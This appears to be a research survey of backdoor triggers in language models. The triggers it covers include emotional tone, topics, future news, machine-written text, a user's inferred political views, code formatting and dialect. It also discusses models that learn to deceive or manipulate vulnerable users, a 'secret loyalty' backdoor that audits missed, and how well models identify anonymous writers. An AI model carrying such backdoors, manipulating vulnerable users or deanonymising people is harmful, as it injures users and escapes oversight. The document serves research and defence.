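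Angry text often contains capitals, repeated exclamation marks and emoji, so Liu and colleagues tested these separately on 500 requests. The figures are averages over the four models:

| Test input | Activation rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0% |
| Neutral request with added capitals | 3.4% |
| Neutral request with repeated punctuation | 5.8% |
| Neutral request with emoji | 31.0% |
| Neutral request with all three | 45.3% |
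| Emotional request with all three removed or normalised | 93.1% |
| Full emotional request | 98.4% |

The emotional wording clearly triggers the backdoor without the visual cues, as Liu and colleagues conclude. But in Qwen2.5, capitals, punctuation and emoji together also triggered it on 65.6% of otherwise neutral requests, which contradicts their conclusion that the cues alone cannot. A user who often writes with these cues could therefore set off a backdoor meant for someone else.

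In a further test, Liu and colleagues compared each neutral request with an emotional version and with a rewrite of that version with the emotion removed. The emotional versions activated the backdoor 93% to 99% of the time, and the other two never did. This rules out the task itself as the trigger, but removing the emotion also removes the emotional vocabulary, which they did not test by itself. A weighted list of swear words and words like "now" and "critical" could therefore still explain much of the result for hostile requests. Such a list is a weaker explanation for cold and humble requests, which activated the backdoor 93% and 98% of the time, though those tones also have stock phrases.

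Two simple tests would help separate the explanations. The first would shuffle the words of a styled request, which keeps the vocabulary but destroys the syntax. The second would replace the characteristic words with plain ones and keep the syntax. A neutral question that quotes a line of scripture would also be a useful hard negative. Without such tests, the word-list explanation looks wrong for choppy sentences, plausible for much of the biblical result, and unresolved for emotion.

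The features a backdoor learns from a person's writing matter to an attacker mainly because they affect who else can trigger it. If Ines Calder regularly writes "wee" and "outwith", a backdoor that learned a list of her favourite words might activate on most of her messages, but it would also activate for her neighbours and for anyone who pasted one of her emails into a chat. A backdoor that combined her vocabulary with her punctuation and sentence structure could be narrower. The same problem arises for code formatting and dialect, which researchers have also used as triggers, and for the style of one named writer.

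### Topics

A topic trigger activates when a conversation turns to a chosen subject, however the user phrases the question. The standard method is virtual prompt injection, which Yan, Yadav and colleagues published in 2024. The trained model answers questions about the subject as if each one included an extra instruction, such as to describe a politician negatively. In their best-known result, 52 poisoned examples, about 0.1% of the training data, raised the share of negative answers to questions about Joe Biden from 0% to 40%.

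Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, compared virtual prompt injection with other ways of slanting a model. They assumed that the attacker builds the model and so can use unlimited poisoned data. They trained Llama 2 to slant its answers about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI, and had GPT-5-nano score each answer's negativity from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.13. Virtual prompt injection raised the average to 0.37, or 0.48 when the training answers contained an ordinary reply followed by a slanted one. Backdoors that needed particular trigger words in the question averaged 0.17 to 0.22.

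Topic triggers scored higher than fixed words, but the comparison is uneven. GPT-4 wrote the answers for virtual prompt injection, while the other attacks relied on text from Llama 2, and Das and colleagues suspect that this explains the difference. When they trained a topic trigger by ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's own answers, it averaged only 0.21.

Even that average overstates the effect. As long as at least half of the training examples were clean, ordinary fine-tuning produced scores between 0.11 and 0.17, close to the original model's. The scores rose to between 0.24 and 0.58 only when every training example was slanted. Without clean examples, nothing teaches the model to confine its negativity to one topic, so it may have become more negative in general. Das and colleagues did not measure negativity on unrelated topics, and the multiple-choice exam they used to test general ability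 wouldn't reveal a change of tone. Their scores measure the strength of the slant, so they can't show how selective the trigger is.

Training the model to be positive had little effect, as the lowest negativity score for any attack was 0.10, against 0.13 for the original model. Das and colleagues note that Llama 2 was already positive about all three subjects, and found that it assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones. A backdoor can therefore detect its topic perfectly and still seem to fail, because the payload hardly differs from what the model would have written anyway.

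A backdoor meant to respond to a topic may also be responding to a list of words. Most questions about Joe Biden contain his name, so a backdoor on that topic could be a name trigger with a few extra words. Abortion has no such proper name, and virtual prompt injection was less effective there at first, scoring 0.20 to 0.25 compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for Biden and OpenAI. But when the training answers included an ordinary reply before the slanted one, the abortion scores rose to 0.46 to 0.52. The earlier weakness therefore probably came from the payload rather than from difficulty recognising the subject.

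Haselhorst and colleagues trained a narrower trigger that combines topic with tone. Their backdoor activates when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, but should stay inactive for ordinary questions about the books. As with their backdoor for federal employees, partial matches changed the model's activations even though the training data included hard negatives. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter raised the mismatch with a clean model to 6.1 standard deviations above the level for harmless prompts, and obsessive prompts about other fictional franchises raised it to 5.0 above that level.

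Another of their backdoors makes the model turn romantic when a user seems acutely emotionally vulnerable. The tone of the message matters because of what it suggests about the person. A passive attacker would wait for such a person to use the model.

### Events after the training cutoff

The model's situation can also be a trigger. The sleeper agents described by Hubinger and colleagues responded to a year written in the prompt. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a written date by training models to activate on news headlines from after the models' original training data ended and to behave normally on older ones. A model that only memorized names from the headlines used to install the backdoor would miss later headlines about other people and events, so it has to rely at least partly on whether the news is familiar.

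Linear probes on the models' activations distinguished past from future events with about 90% accuracy. Further training on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors more effectively than it removed ones with simpler triggers, though the difference was smaller in the largest model tested. Backdoors with abstract triggers aren't always so easy to remove. After Liu and colleagues fine-tuned two poisoned models on clean instructions, the emotional backdoor still activated 94% and 90% of the time, while a backdoor triggered by a written year fell to 81% and 75%.

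A trigger based on future events can't single out a person, since the news changes for everyone at once. But it shows that a backdoor can depend on how the input relates to what the model learned in training, not only on features of the text.

### Text that a machine wrote

Du and colleagues' attack is an early case of a trigger based on who or what wrote the text. They trained classifiers to give a chosen label to text written by a language model and to classify human text normally. To produce the machine text, they used GPT-2 to add a continuation to a human sentence for short texts, and a paraphrasing model to rewrite the original for long ones.

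Continuations activated the backdoor 96.6% to 100% of the time across four datasets and two classifiers. But continuations also add length and new content, and the comparison did not include human sentences continued by another human. So the classifiers could have responded to length or to an abrupt change of subject halfway through. Paraphrasing avoids most of this problem, but it needed about 40% of the training data to be poisoned to match what continuations achieved with 5%.

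In another experiment, Du and colleagues trained six versions of the generator and linked the output of each to a different internal state of the model under attack. The poisoned model clearly separated the six kinds of text, but it may have been sorting them by topic rather than by machine author, because the generators had been steered towards different content, such as women, Muslims or toxic remarks.

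*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* describes a similar attack, triggered by text that an outside language model has rewritten, and reports an average activation rate of 97.35% on classifiers. Wei and colleagues tried this on their four fine-tuned models, using GPT-3.5 as the rewriter. On general instructions, it activated the backdoor only 17% to 60.5% of the time. On support tickets, activation rates were higher, but false activation rates ranged from 15% to 97.5%. In the worst case, DeepSeek-14B produced the payload almost as often on untouched tickets (97.5%) as on rewritten ones (98.5%).

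This probably happened because the model had learned how GPT-3.5's text differs from the clean examples in its training data, and ordinary support tickets differ from those examples in some of the same ways. A backdoor aimed at one writer could fail in the same way if the attacker's clean examples came from people whose writing differs from that of the service's other users.

Machine authorship may also confound the style experiments, since a language model rewrote the styled texts in all the recent ones. You and Lowd's plain paraphrases and Liu and colleagues' rewrites without emotion show that rewriting alone doesn't explain their results. But Liu and colleagues used the same rewriting process for their emotional test requests as for their training examples, and no real users took part. A backdoor trained on a language model's imitation of anger might respond less reliably to a person who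 is actually angry.

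## Inferred traits of the user as triggers

Ines Calder never states that she is Scottish or that she supports rent control, so a backdoor triggered by either trait works only if the model can infer the trait and training has tied the payload to the trait itself. Models can infer at least some traits, as *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports in its title. It is harder to confirm that the payload is tied to the trait, because people who share a trait also tend to share vocabulary, topics and requests, and a backdoor may respond to any of these instead.

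### Users with extreme political views

In the best-controlled experiment, Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician, a backdoor they call a "narrow secret loyalty". When a user's messages show extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the models encourage the user to act. With everyone else, they behave like normal assistants and refuse harmful requests.

The trigger has two parts, and the training data contained hard negatives for each. In some, the conversation looked similar but the user lacked the relevant views. In others, the user had extreme views that favoured a different politician. Lamerton and Roger also tested the models on conversations with new user characteristics and writing styles, written by a language model that had not written any of the training data. This makes it less likely that the backdoor was responding to one generator's stock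 phrases.

| Model (Qwen2.5) | Activation rate | Selectivity for the user's views | Selectivity for the politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 70.0% | 98.0% | 99% |
| 7B | 69.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 32B | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 7B, trained without negative examples | 77.0% | 78.0% | 81% |

The figures for the politician come from only 100 conversations per model. Model size made no visible difference. Diluting the poisoned examples with ordinary conversations weakened the backdoor only slightly. When poisoned examples made up between 3% and 12.5% of the training data, activation rates were 55.5% to 64.5%, and both kinds of selectivity were at least 98.5%.

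The trigger is less clearly a trait of the user. In Lamerton and Roger's published sample conversations, the user with extreme views also asks how to act on them, so the model could be responding to that type of request, regardless of who makes it. A test that separates the user's views from the request would need users who reveal such views and then ask for something ordinary, such as help with a CV. None of the test sets includes such users, and this payload would hardly fit their conversations. A payload that can appear in any reply, such as a subtle error, would make the test possible.

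The backdoor was also less dependable when an automated agent played the user. It activated in 10 of 20 conversations with the 7B model, 8 of 20 with the 32B model, and only 3 of 60 with the three models trained on diluted data. The trigger may therefore depend partly on how the synthetic training conversations unfold, as well as on the views they express. Audits that used only the models' inputs and outputs mostly failed to find the backdoor, even when the auditor knew which politician it favoured.

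### Learning a category instead of an individual

The last row of the table shows a control, a 7B model that Lamerton and Roger trained only on conversations in which the backdoor should activate. Its activation rate was slightly higher, but it also produced the payload on 22% of the conversations that lacked the required views and on 19% of those about other politicians.

The 22% is an average of two rates. The backdoor activated 5% of the time when the user had no extreme views and 39% of the time when the user had extreme views *against* the favoured politician. The model had apparently learned to respond to extreme talk about this politician, whichever side the user was on.

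The other politicians who most often triggered the backdoor by mistake shared political characteristics with the intended one. It activated in 9 of 17 conversations about one alternative politician and in none of 11 about another. These samples are small, and the automatic judge counted some harmless replies as activations. Lamerton and Roger think the true overall rate is closer to 13% than 19%. But the pattern suggests that the model had become loyal to a kind of politician.

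Positive examples alone don't show where a category ends, so "this politician", "politicians of this party" and "politicians with this manner" fit the examples equally well.

In this experiment, the individual is the person whom the payload benefits, not the user who triggers it. The same reasoning applies to users, but the task would be harder. A politician's name appears in the conversation, which lets the model easily tell her from her colleagues. If Ines's name isn't in the input, the model has only her traits to identify her by. Hard negatives from other Scottish tenants would narrow a backdoor aimed at her, but they would help rule out only the kinds of people the attacker thought to include.

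### How a developer formats code

A user can also reveal a trait without expressing any opinion. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used the formatting of a programmer's code as the trigger. Many programmers run a formatter, a tool that rearranges line breaks and spacing without changing what the code does. The main trigger was the layout produced by Yapf, a Python formatter. The payload was a security flaw in the code the model suggested.

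This kind of trigger suits a passive attacker because a coding assistant reads the surrounding unfinished file when it completes a function. A developer who uses Yapf therefore supplies the trigger with every request.

In one test, the model completed functions in real Python files where careless handling of input could create a security flaw. It wrote flawed code in 90.9% of cases when the file was formatted with Yapf and in 5.8% when it was unformatted. The original model's rate was 3.4% for both. Across five types of flaw, the rate in such tests ranged from 35.3% to 95.2% with the trigger and from 1.1% to 9.5% without it. On 1,000 randomly chosen files, which often gave less opportunity for the flaw, the input-handling backdoor activated 46.8% of the time.

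In the tests on relevant files, formatting worked at least as well as a fixed phrase for all five types of flaw. This is surprising because literary styles were harder to install than rare words. Tran and colleagues attribute the advantage to formatting being present throughout the file. A formatter is also perfectly consistent, unlike a human writer.

They then looked for the trigger inside the model by plotting its activations for formatted and unformatted code in two dimensions. The two kinds of input did not visibly separate after the first or eighth layer, and separated only slightly after the sixteenth. Such plots discard most of the information in the activations, so a linear probe might still have told the inputs apart. The model must distinguish them somewhere, because its completions differ so sharply.

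Tran and colleagues describe an attacker who chooses the trigger to match a "targeted developer's profile", for example by studying the developer's public code. But the styles they tested are all common standards: Yapf's default format and four others, including Google's and Facebook's. Their survey found that 68% of the most popular Python projects on GitHub require contributors to follow a set style. Formatting may therefore reflect the project more than the person, and a backdoor aimed at one Yapf user would also affect every other Yapf user.

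The false activation rates don't measure how often the backdoor activates for users of other formatters either, because the comparison files were unformatted. Code formatted with Black, a popular alternative to Yapf, would be a natural hard negative.

Two further experiments suggest that a developer's personal habits would make a worse trigger. The first compared the five styles, and Yapf's, the most distinctive, gave the largest gap between inputs with and without the trigger. In a test on code that runs system commands, a model with a Yapf backdoor produced flaws in 24.4% of completions for unformatted files, compared with 18.1% for the original model and 48% to 54% for models with the other four styles as triggers. An individual's spacing preferences are probably less distinctive than any of these styles.

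The second experiment changed some of Yapf's settings. In a smaller model, the activation rate for the input-handling flaw fell from about 97% to 91%, and it fell further with more changes. When Tran and colleagues added slightly altered formats to the poisoned training data, the rate stayed above 98% with up to five changes. They present this as robustness, which helps an attacker who wants to reach as many Yapf users as possible but makes the backdoor less selective for one who wants to reach a single developer with unusual settings.

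### Dialect

Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025), in *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, used African American English as the trigger. They fine-tuned small models on ordinary instructions mixed with a few prompts in the dialect, each paired with a toxic, racially stereotyped reply. They then gave the models prompts in African American English and the same prompts translated into Standard American English, and scored the replies with an automatic toxicity classifier.

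The table shows scores for models trained with no poisoned examples and with 200. Each cell gives the score for African American English first, then the score for Standard American English.

| Model | No poisoned examples | 200 with about 4,000 clean examples | 200 with 15,000 clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.6 / 0.3 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 66.1 / 7.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 / 0.8 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 2.4 / 1.8 |
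| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.0 / 0.7 | 2.5 / 2.1 | 24.1 / 1.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 / 0.4 | 14.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 / 0.5 |

All eight poisoned models gave more toxic replies to African American English than to Standard English, although the gap was less than one point in two of them. With the smaller clean set, the toxicity score for African American English was about twice the score for Standard English in the 1B Llama model and about eight times the score in the 3B model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible.

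The rest of the data doesn't support that conclusion. With the larger clean set, the same number of poisoned examples had almost no effect on the 3B model and the greatest effect on the 1B model. The 3B model also scored 16.6 on the dialect after training on 50 poisoned examples and 1.5 after 100. Abbas and colleagues give no margins of error, and swings this large suggest that chance differences between training runs strongly affect the results.

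The trigger for the toxic replies is also somewhat uncertain. The study has no control model trained on the same toxic replies paired with Standard English prompts, and the training data included no hard negatives, such as harmless answers to prompts in African American English or another informal dialect. The models may therefore have responded to informality in general. The 3B Llama model already gave more toxic replies to the dialect before any poisoning, so the poisoning may partly have strengthened an existing bias. The average toxicity score also doesn't measure how often the backdoor activated, because a few extremely toxic replies and many mildly toxic ones can produce the same average.

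An attacker who wants to harm a group doesn't need the backdoor to distinguish one member from another, but may want it to require a second condition besides group membership. *BadFair* (2024) ties its target output to both a trigger and a hidden group feature, because an ordinary trigger affects every group in much the same way.

### Models that learn to target users without an attacker

Training can also unintentionally make a model treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted to do something harmful. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved when the chatbot encouraged them to do it.

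Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. It identified them from background information about their character, which typically implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on this cue. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the model trained with 2% such users scored the same as the original model.

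They describe the result as a form of backdoor that needs no malicious attacker. Unlike in the attacks above, nobody chose the condition or the behaviour, and training produced both because they increased approval. The condition must therefore predict which users will reward the behaviour, whereas an attacker can pick any phrase or trait.

A developer who searched for poisoned examples would find none, because those users really gave that feedback. But the condition occurs naturally in the training conversations, so a developer who reads enough of them can see the behaviour. Outside testers don't have those conversations, so the behaviour is harder for them to detect.

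Williams and colleagues also point out, without testing it, that personalisation could narrow the condition to one person. A model that learns from one person's feedback and has access to their profile, for instance through a memory feature, could learn harmful behaviour that appears only with that profile.

### When the model can't tell who is who

Later work suggests that this kind of targeting works only when the input makes the user's trait reasonably clear. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on the reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from 0% to 50%, then tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

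The model became more lenient with everyone instead of learning to single out validation-seekers. For every 10 percentage points that Zhang and colleagues added to the share of validation-seekers in training, the model cleared at-fault posters about 3 to 4 percentage points more often. Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce this effect. In the runs with the larger shares, the increase averaged 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong and 13 points for those who made no request.

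This is probably because the model couldn't identify the validation-seekers. Users' opening messages predicted their goals with a balanced accuracy of only 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. When Zhang and colleagues stated the goal in the training conversations, the model learned to target validation-seekers. It then cleared at least 96% of the posters who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals.

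An attacker who uses an inferred trait as a trigger is limited by how well the model can recognise that trait. If training rewards the payload for people whom the model can't recognise as having it, the behaviour may spread to everyone. However, the attacker can choose a trait that shows clearly in what people write.

Models don't always learn to vary their answers by a user's trait, even when the training data states it outright. In an exploratory experiment from *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) trained models on a balanced mixture of Democratic and Republican preferences, with the user's party named in every example. Mistral 7B then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about 19% to 24% of 160 new survey questions, while Qwen2.5 1.5B did so for only 3% to 4%. Each model had a single training run,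 so part of this difference may be chance.

### Differences already present in ordinary models

Some models respond differently to different users even though nobody deliberately trained them to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that their political stance shifted with the terms a user chose, the premises of the question and the ideology the user declared. If a suspect model answers left-wing and right-wing users differently, that difference alone is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor, and a tester needs to compare the model with one that has no backdoor.

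The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows how easily such a difference can look like sabotage. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, by the security company CrowdStrike, reported that the model wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the religious movement Falun Gong, although these were irrelevant to the task. According to The Hacker News (2025), 19% of the code had vulnerabilities without such mentions, compared with 27.2% when the prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet.

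According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. CrowdStrike suggests that politically slanted training led the model to associate these words with something negative, which then affected its code. The size of the effect fits that explanation better than a deliberate backdoor. An attacker would want insecure code to be rare without the trigger and common with it, but here the rate rose by only about eight percentage points.

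A hidden instruction can also produce targeting without any special training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They recorded which of two options each model recommended with no instruction to favour either, then told it in the system prompt to steer customers towards the other. Each customer either mentioned a vulnerability, such as being short of money, or stated the opposite in an otherwise matching message.

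Their measure of targeting compares four rates:

$$\tau=(e_{\text{goal, vulnerable}}-e_{\text{no goal, vulnerable}})-(e_{\text{goal, control}}-e_{\text{no goal, control}})$$

Each *e* is the share of replies that use the customer's disclosure as a reason or as pressure to accept the operator's option. The subtraction removes the model's normal behaviour and any increase in pressure that the instruction causes for all customers. A positive τ means the instruction raised the rate more for vulnerable customers than for others.

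In nine open models given a plain instruction to promote the operator's option, τ was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 for those in distress. Customers who knew little about the subject faced less of this pressure than those who knew a lot (τ = −3.4). Overall, 12 of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial strain to promote the option.

The plain instruction didn't mention vulnerable customers, so the models themselves identified which disclosures would help to persuade someone. The behaviour depends on the system prompt, although it resembles a backdoor triggered by an inferred trait. An investigator can tell the two apart by running the same weights without the instruction, as with an altered chat template.

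## How well language models recognise an individual writer

A dialect or a political view identifies only a group. To identify one person, a model would have to recognise the combination of habits that sets her writing apart. Scholars were measuring such habits long before language models existed. In a 1963 study, Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace investigated who wrote several of the *Federalist Papers*, 18th-century political essays that both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had claimed. They compared how often the two men used function words, the small words such as "by", "to" and "upon" that connect the parts of a sentence. People use these words on any subject and seldom think about them, so their frequencies depend more on the writer than on the topic. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, also covers punctuation, sentence length and syntax.

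A widely used measure, Burrows's Delta, compares writers A and B over the n most common words:

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|z_i(A)-z_i(B)\right|$$

Here zᵢ(A) is how many standard deviations A's rate for word i lies above or below the average. If A uses "which" one standard deviation more often than average and B half a standard deviation less often, that word adds 1.5 to the sum. A small Delta means the two write alike. The method needs writing samples from every candidate that are long enough to give stable word frequencies.

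### Naming the author of a single text

The best current models can often identify a writer without samples to compare against. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave five models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, tools or list of candidates, so they had to name the writer from memory. They also listed their observations and stated how confident they were.

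The largest test used 15,136 peer reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the models can't have memorised the answers. Hal Daumé III, one of the study's researchers and a former programme co-chair of the conference, ran this part of the study alone. Six volunteers contributed another 398 reviews from their own files. The remaining texts were public but first appeared online after the release of Claude Opus 5.5.

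| Texts | Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% | 5.4% |
| Reviews from six volunteers | 56.3% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 9.3% | 2.5% |
| New research papers (any co-author counts) | 57.3% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 28.9% | 10.1% |
| New signed reviews from journals | 39.3% | 28.4% | 30.7% | 24.1% | 9.9% |
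| New stories and novel excerpts | 34.6% | 21.5% | 20.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% |
| New Reddit comments (username) | 31.8% | 17.2% | 10.2% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

Every row except the ICML one excludes texts that an AI-text detector labelled as machine-written. This affects the journal reviews most, because the detector flagged about half of them. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for only 3.5% of those, so letting a chatbot write the text hides the author fairly well.

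On 2,000 of the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 55% to 76% when the prompt included the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers. Some reviewers had opted out of the list, so the highest possible accuracy was 84%.

The stronger models' stated confidence was also a good guide to whether they were right. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of at least 80%. DeepSeek, the only open-weight model in the study, was right about 5% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged 43%. Most of the backdoor experiments described so far used open models much smaller than the leading ones, and those models may not recognise writers as well as Fable 5.2 does.

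Desai and colleagues ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. It named the right user every time for 25% of them, never for 63%, and only some of the time for the other 12%. Luck therefore played a small part in whether the model recognised the user.

A refusal to answer is weak evidence that a model can't recognise someone. Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments when the researchers used it through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, but for only 14 when they queried it directly. In an early run, the coding tool also passed the account holder's email address to the model, which quoted it when attributing a text by that person. For this reason, the main experiments used direct queries. Anyone who runs a similar test through a personal account risks the same leak.

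### Which writers the models know

Fable 5.2 identified the username behind 69% of the tested Reddit comments written by people with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over a year. This is the study's most quoted figure for Reddit, but it is based on only 165 comments and does not apply to less active users.

| User's posts and comments in the forum over a year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
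|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

For fiction, recognition rises even more steeply with how well known the author is. Fable 5.2 named the author of 4% of stories by people with no profile on the book-review site Goodreads, and of all 34 stories by authors with at least 10,000 ratings there. Opus 5.5 recognised 66% of the standard reviews by the two most senior researchers among the six volunteers, and 23% of those by the other four.

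The obvious explanation is that the models were trained on a lot of these people's writing. Outsiders can't inspect the leading models' training data, so Desai and colleagues gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 recognised 76% of ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings separated the accounts it recognised from the others with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the accounts' posting activity. This is still a correlation, but exposure to the person's writing seems the best explanation.

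Giving the models more time to reason mainly helped with people they knew slightly. The table shows accuracy on Reddit comments at the lowest and highest reasoning settings in the experiment, grouped by each model's own familiarity rating:

| Familiarity | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0% → 8% | 0% → 0.5% | 5% → 8% |
| A little familiar | 8% → 38% | 11% → 34% | 28% → 40% |
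| Moderately familiar | 70% → 85% | 61% → 76% | 57% → 64% |
| Very familiar | 88% → 89% | 76% → 88% | 71% → 82% |

Desai and colleagues compare this to the way reasoning helps models recall obscure facts. The increase from 8% to 38% is based on only about 19 accounts, so its size is uncertain, but it suggests that a model has more stored about minor writers than its quick answers show.

Length matters too, although the evidence is less clear. Fable 5.2 named the author of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of stories over 4,000 words. Better-known authors may publish longer stories, which would account for some of the gap. Every Reddit comment in the study had at least 200 words. The message from Ines Calder has 28. If she has published almost nothing online, these results suggest current models would almost never name her as its author.

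### Writers who tested themselves

Several writers had noticed the ability on their own seven months before that study appeared. The journalist Kelsey Piper described the best-known case in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column about a Ukrainian television series into Claude Opus 4.7, with memory switched off, and it named Piper as the most likely author. ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matt Yglesias, and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Claude gave the same answer when a friend tried it on another computer and when Piper queried the model directly.

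A political column is close to what Piper usually publishes, so the other tests were more surprising. Claude also recognised Piper as the writer of a draft progress report about a school pupil, a film review and part of a fantasy novel, though it needed about 500 words of the novel. Both Claude and ChatGPT recognised a college application essay that Piper had written 15 years earlier. The essay's subject may have helped, since it describes competitive debating, which Piper has written about in public.

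Less famous people soon repeated the experiment. *Claude knows who you are* (2026) reports the same result for a blogger who claims to be one of the most minor personalities on the internet. Claude said it knew nothing about the blogger when asked directly, yet it reliably produced the right name from two new paragraphs about a sport the blogger had hardly mentioned online. This is an exception to the pattern with familiarity ratings, and it shows that asking a model whether it knows a person is an imperfect way to find out what it has stored.

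Jeff Kaufman, a prolific blogger, found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini could all recognise his writing from three short new passages, including an email to the board of a dance organisation. But none recognised it from any of four drafts of his 2003 college application, which were between 332 and 602 words long. Kaufman concluded that his style had changed more than Piper's. The ICML reviews were about six years old when the models attributed them, so a style can evidently stay recognisable for that long. The only evidence over two decades is a handful of essays by two people, and the results are mixed.

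Another blogger tried eight passages and had four successes, all of which seemed to depend on the subject matter. Piper also tested friends who publish little under their real names, and Claude couldn't name them. The Reddit results have since weakened the conclusion of *Anonymity Is Fine If You're Not Famous*, which was a fair reading of the reports available in the spring. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79% of the comments from the C++ forum, and someone who posts 500 times a year in a programming forum isn't famous in any ordinary sense. Recognition depends on how much of a person's writing the model was trained on.

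One of Piper's failed tests may be the most useful for thinking about backdoors. Claude couldn't identify a friend of hers from what the friend had said in a private chat group, but it guessed two other members of the group, including Piper. Given another friend's writing, it named yet another friend. Piper thinks people pick up habits of style from their social circle. A commenter on the article in The Argument suggested instead that Claude may guess Piper readily because few writers are known for running this kind of test. Under either explanation these are false matches, and nobody systematically measured how often a model attributes other people's text to a given writer. The self-tests measured only how often it recognises the writer's own.

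### Style or subject matter?

A person can be identified by what she writes about, whatever her style. *Large scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes agents that read a handful of someone's anonymous comments, infer the person's location, job and interests, and then search the web for somebody who fits. The method identified users of Hacker News, Reddit and LinkedIn, as well as people in anonymised interview transcripts, with high precision among tens of thousands of candidates. Even if Ines rewrote her message in flawless business English, the dispute with her landlord would still be a clue to her identity.

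The models that Desai and colleagues tested couldn't search the web, but they could still use remembered facts, such as who wrote a paper cited in a review. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and for 17% of the rest. Only 106 of the 1,559 reviews contained such a citation, so self-citation can't explain most of the successes.

To test how much the model could infer from subject matter alone, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only the topics of 34 recent papers and asked it to name two people who work on each problem. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords and 53% of the time when given the title and abstract. When it had the full text and was asked who wrote it, it named an author 76% of the time. Much of its success with papers could therefore come from knowing who works on which problems.

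Opus 5.5 correctly guessed the reviewer 28% of the time from a review, compared with 2% from the title and abstract of the paper under review. This doesn't show that style made the difference, because a review also contains opinions, favourite references and sometimes a description of the reviewer. In one case, Fable 5.2 explained a correct answer partly by the reviewer's style, which combined British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. It also cited content, namely the reviewer's self-description as a wellbeing researcher and a specialist's view of the debate over economic growth and happiness.

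Paraphrasing separates the two better. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts so that the content stayed the same and the author's style was harder to identify, and then asked the models again. These are the results for Opus 5.5, averaged over two rewrites of each text and with machine-written texts included:

| Texts | Original | Rewritten | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
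| Reviews from six volunteers | 41.2% | 15.6% | 62% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 38% |
| Journal reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 29% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.4% | 19% |
| Research papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 10% |

Style evidently matters a good deal for the volunteers' reviews and very little for papers. The percentages in the last column are rough estimates of its contribution, because a rewrite can keep traces of style, such as the order in which someone makes points, and can also blur a detail of the content that helps identify the author. In the stories, for example, a novelist's recurring themes and characters survive a paraphrase, though many readers would count them as part of the novelist's style.

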